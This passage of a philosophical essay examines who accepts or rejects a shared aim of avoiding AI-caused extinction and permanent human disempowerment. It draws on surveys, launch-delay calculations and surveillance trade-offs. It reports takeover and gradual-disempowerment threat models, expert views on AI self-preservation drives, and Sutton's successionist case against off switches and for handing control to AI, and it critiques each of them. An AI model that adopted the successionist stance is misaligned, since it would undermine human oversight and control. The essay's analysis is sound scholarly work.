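|---|---|---|
| A drone chooses whom to kill in a small war | No machine should ever choose to take a human life (Vatican) | Only if such weapons could lead to extinction or loss of control |
| AI does most paid work, and everyone shares the income | Replacing more and more human work harms humanity (Vatican) | No, if people keep political power |
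| An AI system decides which treatment a patient receives | The decision must always rest with a person (Vatican) | No |
| Public services use AI, and nobody can opt out | People must be able to refuse without disadvantage (Chaudhary) | Only if it becomes part of an irreversible loss of control |

Someone who fears only extinction could welcome the second and third of these practices, and might regard them as the reward for making AI safe. A bishop might think that a world without work or human doctors had already lost much of what he wanted to protect. Both can endorse the shared aim, but they would disagree about a text that presented that aim as one part of human dignity.

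The bishop's support has two advantages. It does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence, so he is unlikely to change his mind if the next few years go well. His reasons are also moral, as Rawls wanted. But a religious party that became dominant might try to enforce the rest of its ideal, and other parties will want some assurance that it won't before they let it write the preamble.

A drafter can find out how much of the agreement is about avoiding catastrophe by asking each religious body about two cases. In the first, AI remains safely under human control but does nearly all the work. In the second, AI complies with every rule about privacy, fairness and employment, but its developers admit that they may soon be unable to stop it. A body that objects only to the first supports human dignity but has not yet accepted the aim of avoiding catastrophe.

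## Finding who rejects the aim and how many accept it

A drafter who has collected reasons for accepting the shared aim also needs to know who rejects it, and why. A few people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for humanity to end or lose control of its future. Many more would hate that outcome but don't believe AI will cause it. Others want to prevent it and agree that AI could cause it, but object to giving that danger priority over the harm AI already does. Each group needs a different response, because arguing for the worth of humanity doesn't address doubts about the forecast, and a better forecast won't persuade someone who welcomes the outcome.

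### Successionists

Successionism is the view that it could be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It has enough supporters to hold meetings. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* described an invitation-only symposium on how to build a "Worthy Successor". When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser called him a brave man for coming.

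The most eminent defender of the view is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who in 2025 won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented people is inevitable.

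Predicting succession doesn't show that anyone should welcome it, so Sutton argues for that separately. He thinks the universe has passed through great stages, from stars to planets to life, and that designed minds are the next. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand what they make and improve it. People can choose to see AI systems as offspring or as strangers, and he wants them to be proud parents. He added that humanity's record is fairly bad, and that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. This lack of influence is his best point against the second half of the shared aim, because it suggests that most people have little power to lose. But people who can't control their government now may be able to later, and permanent disempowerment would rule that out.

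Sutton has also compared an off switch for AI to a button that disables a disobedient child. When a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA" (reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*). In a Toronto talk, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical (reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*).

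The blog post *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* takes the family comparison literally. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is a later thing that you caused and that resembles you, whether or not it shares your DNA. By this definition, AI systems are our descendants because they inherit human culture, and evolved creatures usually indulge their descendants even when they turn out very different. One reader replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, but love particular human beings and humanity in general. It is also hard to see why being a parent would oblige anyone to let their children kill them.

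Patel accepted all four of Sutton's steps but disagreed with him about how to respond. He pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted before joining them. He added that parents don't plan a child's whole career, but they do try to raise an honest person. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". His first step was that nobody speaks for humanity. This is partly because people have not agreed on what to say, and an agreement on the shared aim would begin to change that. Sutton has given a reason to expect such an agreement to fail, but not a reason to oppose it.

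Not everyone journalists call a successionist agrees with him. Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label hides a larger group in Silicon Valley who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Members of this group might sign a text against extinction while taking "humanity" to include whatever they become.

Public remarks are a poor guide to who believes what. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post and the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk has also called AI a fundamental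 risk to the existence of human civilization, as Scher and colleagues note. He may believe both, and a drafter would have to ask him to find out.

Some people reject only half of the aim. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an acquaintance at a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but much better than everyone dying. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, gives the current name for the idea that humanity will, or should, hand over control gently and by choice. Predicting a handover is very different from endorsing one, and Teslo's acquaintance sounds more resigned than persuaded. He might support the whole aim if he thought anyone could still achieve it.

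*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such ideas spread because the danger is painful to think about, and a doctrine that presents catastrophe as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well be true, but correct beliefs can be comforting too, so Sutton's argument still needs an answer.

### Antinatalists and negative utilitarians

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. In his view, if a person never exists, the absence of her pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no drawback. He concluded that people should stop having children, and that it would be better for humanity to end sooner rather than later.

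Critics reply that Benatar treats pain and pleasure unequally without good reason. If a missing pleasure is bad only when somebody misses it, a missing pain should be good only when somebody is relieved. Benatar answers that the asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. One other explanation is that a miserable person can complain of having been born, while an unborn person can't complain of anything.

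Benatar thinks a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, so he doesn't recommend killing. He can condemn an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, while regretting only the way humanity ended.

Negative utilitarians think that reducing suffering matters more than anything else, or is all that matters. In 1958 R. N. Smart objected that a ruler with a weapon able to destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to use it. Some negative utilitarians accept this in theory but reject it in practice, because a real attempt would probably fail and leave the survivors worse off. Negative utilitarians also have a particular reason to fear AI, since a system that replaced humanity might create vast numbers of minds that suffer. A negative utilitarian can therefore work alongside people who want humanity to survive, but she would change sides if she became convinced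 that a takeover would leave less suffering in the universe.

### Whether a drafter may call them unreasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls limited the overlapping consensus to reasonable doctrines. Reasonable people, in his sense, will propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and they accept that honest, intelligent people can disagree about the deepest questions. He thought a society had to keep unreasonable doctrines in check but did not have to win over the people who held them.

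This would be a convenient way to deal with successionists, and it is partly legitimate, because somebody who would build humanity's replacement without others' agreement is not offering fair terms. But the limit applies to what people are prepared to do to others, so Benatar counts as reasonable. So does Sutton, if he means what he told Patel about voluntary change, although his remark about human DNA leaves some doubt. The limit does exclude Smart's ruler, who is prepared to destroy humanity.

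The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected that Rawls built his own liberal values into the word "reasonable", so anyone who qualified was bound to agree with him. A drafter would make the same mistake by calling people unreasonable because they reject the shared aim. Everyone still counted as reasonable would then accept the aim by definition, so their agreement would not be evidence of a consensus. The standard for reasonableness has to be independent of the aim, and the aim's supporters have to meet it too. A government that planned to prevent extinction by conquering its rivals would not meet the standard, even though it shares the aim.

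Even an independent standard would not settle every dispute. If nine people in ten voted to hand control to an AI system, the change would still be imposed on the tenth and on everyone born afterwards. Sutton could reply that a ban imposes just as much on people who want to build successors. But people can lift a ban, while permanent disempowerment is by definition irreversible. That answers Sutton well if the ban is temporary, but much less well if it is permanent.

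Even if a drafter decides that a successionist with a data centre has no claim to be persuaded, he can still use the data centre to undermine the agreement's aim. It is more honest to report that the agreement does not include him, and to design the measures on the assumption that he will not cooperate.

### People who doubt the danger

Doubters already agree that humanity matters. They think that AI is software, that its builders can turn it off, and that those who predict catastrophe have not explained how it would happen. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called the idea of an AI catastrophe a ghost story. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the doubters' complaints, including that pessimists assign probabilities without evidence and wrongly compare AI to nuclear weapons.

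In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) gives the usual replies and admits that he mostly sympathises with those who worry. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, so it would be strange if nothing could surpass it. A system could do damage without a robot body by deceiving or persuading people into acting for it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise that killing people is wrong. Häggström answers that this confuses facts with values, since a system might understand our morality perfectly and not share it. He concedes that none of this is proof.

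Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. Two-thirds came from academics and about 9% from AI safety researchers. The answers fell into two clusters, from respondents who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

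| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better at science than the best humans is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
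| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |

The first and third rows add up to more than 100%, so about one expert in five must have agreed with both. These people think others exaggerate the danger but still want researchers to be concerned about it. They could support many precautions.

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Field infers that clearer explanations would help. They might, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one AI safety fellowship. The percentages are rough because nine in ten people didn't reply. They may also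 be out of date, since Field warns that rapid progress can invalidate surveys only a few years old.

### People who object to the priority

Some critics accept that AI could be catastrophic but want people to talk about that risk less. *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) argues that dramatic talk of existential risk draws attention away from current harms and from the question of who will gain or lose from AI. It also argues that technology magnates have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about the ethics of their own products. A company head can look responsible by warning of extinction in ten years while avoiding a law that would cost the company money now.

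The disagreement is partly moral. Bristow and colleagues describe one camp as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future ones. The other gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens today. Critics in the second camp add that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. Someone with the second camp's priorities can accept every estimate of the risk and still want regulators to start with software that rejects job applicants because of their race.

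Häggström replies that nobody should assume a fixed supply of attention, since a scare about extinction might make people take AI's other harms more seriously too. He cites two early studies. Grunewald (2023) found that attention and funding for AI ethics grew substantially between the open letters of spring 2023 and the end of that year. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who first read about existential risk became more willing to tackle problems such as bias. Häggström calls this evidence inconclusive, and GPT-4 came out the same spring as the open letters, which could have raised interest in AI generally. The studies also don't show what happens in a legislature that has time for only one AI bill.

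In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would remove the boundary between the camps by counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether the harm is a biased decision or an engineered plague. They want people to judge each project on its merits. This would bring both camps into the same meetings, but a funder who can support only one project would still have to compare a small, certain harm with an enormous, uncertain one.

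Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. Bristow and colleagues record grievances on both sides, including ethicists' complaint that people worried about extinction had dismissed their work as "pet issues". Many of these critics could accept the shared aim, because it does not rank extinction above every other concern, but they refuse a text that does. A drafter can often keep their support by leaving out words such as "most important" and choosing measures that also help with existing harms.

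### How bad people think extinction would be

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's comparison on the public. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. They then asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They asked those who ranked them in that order whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad, meaning much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover.

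Different groups read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, since survivors could recover and have a long future but extinction would leave none. In the last, the happy-future version, any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world better than today's in every way. The researchers repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans. They repeated only the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

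| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected*

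Without a prompt, most people seem to think about the people who would die. Adding a few sentences about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often fail to consider the long term, and that more of them might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected. The added sentences may instead have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In either case, opinions that change this much after a few sentences aren't settled.

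The second question also went only to people who had ranked extinction last. This excluded 44 of 257 people in the plain British version and 34 of 99 Oxford students. Some of them probably answered carelessly, but anyone who really preferred extinction to a ruined world would also have been excluded.

### Whether people would put it first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, looked more directly at people who don't mind human extinction. They surveyed 185 Americans online in July 2022, 143 Chinese people in February 2023 and another 251 Americans in March 2024.

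| If humanity went extinct within about a century, it would be | US 2022 | China 2023 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| Neither good nor bad | 25% | 21% | 27% |
| Good | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The similarity between the two countries is encouraging, although 143 people can't represent China. About 17 people answered "good" in 2024, and nobody knows how many of them had AI successors in mind and how many were just disillusioned with humanity. The quarter who answered "neither" are a bigger problem for someone drafting an agreement, because they might sign any version without being willing to defend it.

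In the 2022 survey, 63% of the Americans sampled also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Respondents in the 2024 survey ranked it against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The surveys sampled different people two years apart, but the change in question probably explains more of the difference than the date does, because it is easier to call something the highest priority without having to compare it with other issues.

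People ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American put the chance this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. But they thought the chance would have to reach 30% and 40% respectively before extinction deserved to come first.

Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, half of the 1,000 American participants first considered a risk to a single city of a million people. This lowered the chance of extinction that they thought would justify top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they ranked extinction against other issues much as before. In the other, participants took a short course on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size. They came away thinking extinction less likely, but their priorities did not change. These results are discouraging for campaigners who hope that better arithmetic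 will make people who already agree with them willing to make sacrifices.

### What people say about AI

None of those questions singled out AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that used the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction risk word for word. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The polls differed in date and setting as well as in who was asked, so they don't show that education makes people complacent. But a campaigner who quotes only the first figure leaves out important evidence that agreement can be much lower.

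Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers from top conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This shows how many see a danger, but someone could give that answer and still oppose every proposed measure.

Most of these figures come from Britain and America, and the Chinese sample was asked about extinction from any cause, so they don't show that the world wants a ban on superintelligence. To show that, a drafter would need to ask the same question in India, Nigeria, Brazil and elsewhere, and ask separately about losing control, because a person who fears extinction may not mind a competent machine government.

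### What a majority for preventing extinction can show

A large majority shows that a politician can endorse the aim without looking eccentric and that few members of the public welcome extinction, but people who welcome it may not be rare in the AI laboratories. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo reported that many people there consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. That is an anecdote, but a few hundred engineers with this view could matter more than millions of voters who don't share it.

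Knowing that most people accept the aim also reveals little about their reasons, so researchers have to ask about those separately. When Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the most popular were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die.

These polls are least informative about what people would give up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI requires regulation, which respondents can support without giving anything up. It also asks whether their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. A poll on the shared aim could add a similar condition, asking whether people would support a halt to more powerful AI even if a rival country might cheat, or even if the halt delayed a treatment that someone in their family needed.

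## Testing the agreement on cases where the reasons conflict

People who fully accept the shared aim may still find, when somebody has to make a decision, that they have agreed to different things. A drafter can check for this in advance with test cases, which are concrete decisions where the parties must say what the aim requires. The drafter gives every party the same facts and works out, for each reason behind the aim, what someone who held only that reason would choose. If the choices differ, the drafter changes the facts one at a time to see whether better evidence could resolve the disagreement.

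The agreement is worth testing on cases where caution means giving up something else that some parties to it value. Other cases are easy. If a developer's own engineers think a new system has an even chance of killing everyone, and that another month's work would make it safe, both someone who cares about future generations and someone who cares only about the living would wait.

### Should advanced AI wait a year?

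One test case is a hypothetical AI system that could cure most diseases but could also cause human extinction. Every developer in the world could hold it back for a year while researchers made it safer.

Let D be the number of people who die each year, and s the share of those deaths that the AI would prevent. A year's delay then costs D × s lives. Let r be the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of extinction. Extinction would cost the lives of the N people now living, and also F future people, to the extent that a party counts them. On average, the delay saves r × (N + F) lives. To a first approximation, it therefore saves more lives than it costs if

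r > D × s / (N + F).

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, s = 1 and F = 0, the threshold is about 0.76 percentage points. This is the world's annual death rate, between seven and eight people per thousand. The United Nations' 2024 projections for 2026, roughly 8.3 billion people and 63 million deaths, give about the same threshold.

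A party who counts ten future people for each person now alive has a threshold of only 0.07 points. Suppose a year's work would cut the risk by 0.1 points, from 5% to 4.9%. The delay would lead to 62 million deaths. On average, it would save about 8 million lives if only living people count, and about 90 million if future people count too. A party who counts only the living would therefore launch, while one who also counts future people would wait, even though both want to avoid extinction and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

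| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Only the living count | One future person for each living person | Ten future people for each living person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 (launch) | 0.38 (launch) | 0.07 (wait) |
| Half | 0.38 (launch) | 0.19 (launch) | 0.03 (wait) |
| A tenth | 0.08 (wait) | 0.04 (wait) | 0.007 (wait) |

*Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points, above which a year's delay saves lives on balance, with the choice that follows if the actual cut is 0.1 points*

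The disagreement disappears in the bottom row. If AI would prevent fewer than about 13% of deaths, even a party who counts only the living would wait for a cut of 0.1 points.

Here s is the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent and that ordinary medicine would not have prevented by then. It can be large even if new treatments take years to pass clinical trials and reach patients. If AI prevented no deaths for the first ten years after launch and all of them after that, launching a year later would still mean one more year of deaths at the full rate. Someone who expects AI to end ageing will put s close to 1, while someone who expects better cancer drugs may put it at a tenth. Two people who both count only the living can therefore disagree about the delay because they disagree about what AI will do for medicine.

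F is harder to settle because nobody can look it up. On the person-affecting view, it is zero or close to it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving extinction extraordinary moral weight and to judging AI with different tools than people use for other policies. On the total view, the threshold falls below one in a quadrillion, using the lower of the two earlier estimates of future people, 10²³.

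### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts lives without accounting for how many years each has left. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill children. If AI gave each person it saved another ten years, and extinction took forty years from each person alive, the threshold for a party who counts only the living would fall from 0.76 to about 0.19 points. If AI ended ageing, everyone would stand to gain about the same number of years, and the original figure would be roughly right.

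The formula also assumes that a launch would succeed. If the system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, it has only an 80% chance of curing anyone, so the expected loss from delay is a fifth smaller than the formula implies.

Other dangers continue during the delay, including wars and engineered pandemics that a safe AI might have helped to prevent. A drafter should subtract the risk that waiting adds from the risk that it removes. For someone who holds the total view, the result decides almost the whole question, because a year's deaths are tiny compared with the whole future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) compares the risk of launching with the risks that build up during a delay. In the model, launching is best when another year would improve the odds of success by no more than those other risks would worsen them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a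 few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A longtermist who thinks the world is very dangerous without AI might therefore choose to launch.

The hardest quantity to estimate is r. Nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes a system, and the delay might make things worse if one developer secretly kept building.

Finally, the formula leaves out permanent disempowerment, which is half of the shared aim. Suppose the delay also cut that risk by one percentage point. A party who considers disempowerment two-thirds as bad as death would add about 0.67 points to the 0.1, bringing the total just above 0.76. She would then wait even if she counted only people alive today. Someone who expects to live happily under a machine government would add nothing to the 0.1.

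### Parties who would not do the sum

A contractualist considers only individual complaints. A woman with terminal cancer who would die during the delay has a very strong complaint against it. Each healthy person can complain only that launching now raises his risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. If the strongest individual complaint decides the matter, the contractualist must reject the delay, however many healthy people it would protect.

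But another contractualist may see a moral difference between exposing people to a danger and failing to give them a cure that does not exist yet. In her view, the developer owes everyone a justification for the risk, and the patient has no right to a rescue that endangers other people. These two contractualists reject the sum for opposite reasons, and a better estimate of s would not change either one's mind.

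Religious parties have their own grounds for refusing it. A Thomist who applies the doctrine of double effect could favour delay without counting lives, because waiting a year is a safer way to get the same cures. But a further year might be safer still, and she would eventually have to ask whether the remaining risk was proportionate to the good. A Muslim jurist who put preventing harm before securing benefits would face the reply that disease is also a harm, and that the law exists partly to preserve life.

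Jewish law gives great weight to saving a life, but it often matters whose life it is. In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Ezekiel Landau forbade an autopsy meant to help future patients because no particular patient was waiting for the result. By similar reasoning, people dying now might have a claim that unborn people lack. But this would stretch his reasoning considerably, since a cure for people dying now is as hypothetical as his future patients were.

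Some believers would also question s. If seventy or eighty years is a full life, a death at ninety is sad, but no one should endanger humanity to prevent it. Bostrom considers a secular version of this view and rejects it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health. The study shows that old people in poor health value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend them.

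### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the wealth that AI might bring. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, around six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption. The growth is worth more than that, so people should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing about 12% of consumption, and people should never start using the AI.

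As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to further consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. People would then use the AI for forty years, become 55 times richer and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra money loses its value faster, with a risk aversion of 2, they would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, they would accept a risk of 2%. Jones says he made up the annual risks for illustration.

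His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble and gives the largest risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for different benefits.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

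In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth is worth little extra risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit anyone. The value of longer life doesn't shrink in the same way. Jones points out that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction, since both are a matter of how long people live.

In Jones's analysis, if AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk that society should accept, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, an awkward result for longtermists, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives. Jones is comparing the use of AI with never using it, however. A longtermist who can have the same benefits later at a lower risk has no reason to accept the higher risk today, and Jones agrees that it may be best to wait until the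 risk stops falling.

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. An August 2025 correction reported an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not. A drafter who receives a precise recommendation from such a model should ask who has checked it.

Jones also mentions that his planner is assumed to be indifferent between 10% of the population dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each individual's risk is the same. Many people would reject this assumption, and anyone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad will find all his figures too high.

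### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, namely ageing. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

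The answer changes a good deal if people can wait. In the basic timing model, research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion every year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people who start with a 5% risk should launch superintelligence immediately, those who start with 20% should wait eight months, and those who start with 50% should wait more than nine years. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the starting risk is extreme, while very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. People should generally wait longer if they care less about benefits in the distant future, and wait less if life after superintelligence would also be much better.

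He then supposes that safety research would speed up once developers had the finished system to study, and slow down again after a year or so. In that model, the best plan is often to reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests also help, because developers can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and hold it back if it fails. But the best plan can still be very dangerous. In one version of the basic model, the best plan for people who start with a 20% risk is to wait a little over a year and then launch with the risk at 17.9%.

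The short waits in the basic model depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that people of every age have a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. Most people die late in life, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model assumes. Changing only the death rate in his formula to the actual one lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the result is still a reason to distrust the claim that concern for the living justifies only short delays.

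The model also counts permanent disempowerment as survival. Bostrom notes that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than his figures suggest, because such a system might not kill everyone. That follows if only death matters, but it leaves out the other half of the shared aim, which is to avoid permanent disempowerment. One reader objected in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI could also leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, which might be worse than killing them.

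Other readers disputed the premise. The researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of moral framework had predetermined the answer, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Another reader replied that people show little concern for distant generations in practice, since they have fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels. Habryka cited rules on storing nuclear waste for hundreds of years as a counterexample.

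Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thought it was worth working out because it could be one part of a more complicated outlook, or one group in a "moral parliament". The right way for a drafter to use the paper is therefore as a statement of what one party to the agreement might want. Bostrom has also argued from the other side, showing in 2003 that a very long delay could be best if future generations count and the delay makes their existence more likely.

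In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too much. But he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A Kantian would want more than majority support, since a majority cannot consent for the people it outvotes.

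Bostrom's calculations also show that the fear of death is an unreliable basis for agreement. He concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poorer people would accept more risk for higher living standards. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take more risk than is best for humanity. A 75-year-old ruler who badly wants to live might therefore hurry the launch, while his 20-year-old subjects would prefer to wait.

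### Prevention that requires watching everyone

Bostrom also made the best-known argument for intrusive prevention, in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys any civilization that discovers it. He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Since a few people in any large population would use one, civilization would survive only if governments could stop almost every attempt.

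Bostrom described a possible surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones, and software would alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledged that such powers could themselves lead to lasting tyranny.

Today, training the most powerful AI systems requires large data centres, which inspectors can monitor without reading anyone's messages. But in his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause until people could run dangerous systems on consumer equipment. A ban that began with inspecting a few hundred buildings might then require access to millions of private computers. This becomes more likely the longer the ban lasts.

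Suppose an international inspectorate asks for permanent power to monitor private computers without a warrant. This would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by two. Someone who holds the total view has to decide how much worse the future would be under a dictatorship. If dictatorship would halve the future's value, the two effects cancel out. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would make a similar comparison for people now alive. A contractualist might accept monitoring that was necessary and strictly limited, because people have a stronger complaint against being killed than against being watched. A republican would refuse unless the inspectorate was accountable to the people it watched. Religious minorities who remember what governments did with lists of their members might also refuse.

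The case also shows that the definition of permanent disempowerment is unclear. If a small group uses AI to rule everyone else forever, some humans still control the future. One party could say the shared aim permits this, while another could say humanity as a whole has lost control. The parties should find out which they mean before anyone proposes an inspectorate.

Other methods of prevention concentrate power even without surveilling the public. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a developer with a clear lead to use some of that lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement system, but the developer's rivals would have to trust it with the lead. A national moratorium that exempted military work would reassure generals but could increase the risk of a coup. A party who most fears runaway machines might accept either arrangement, while one who fears domination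 might consider both as bad as the original danger.

### Handing over control by degrees

People might also give up control because they like the results, which happens in neither the delay nor the surveillance case. Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues consider this possibility in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms needed workers and customers. Rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, and the soldiers might refuse to obey. If AI can do this work more cheaply, people lose much of their influence even if no AI rebels.

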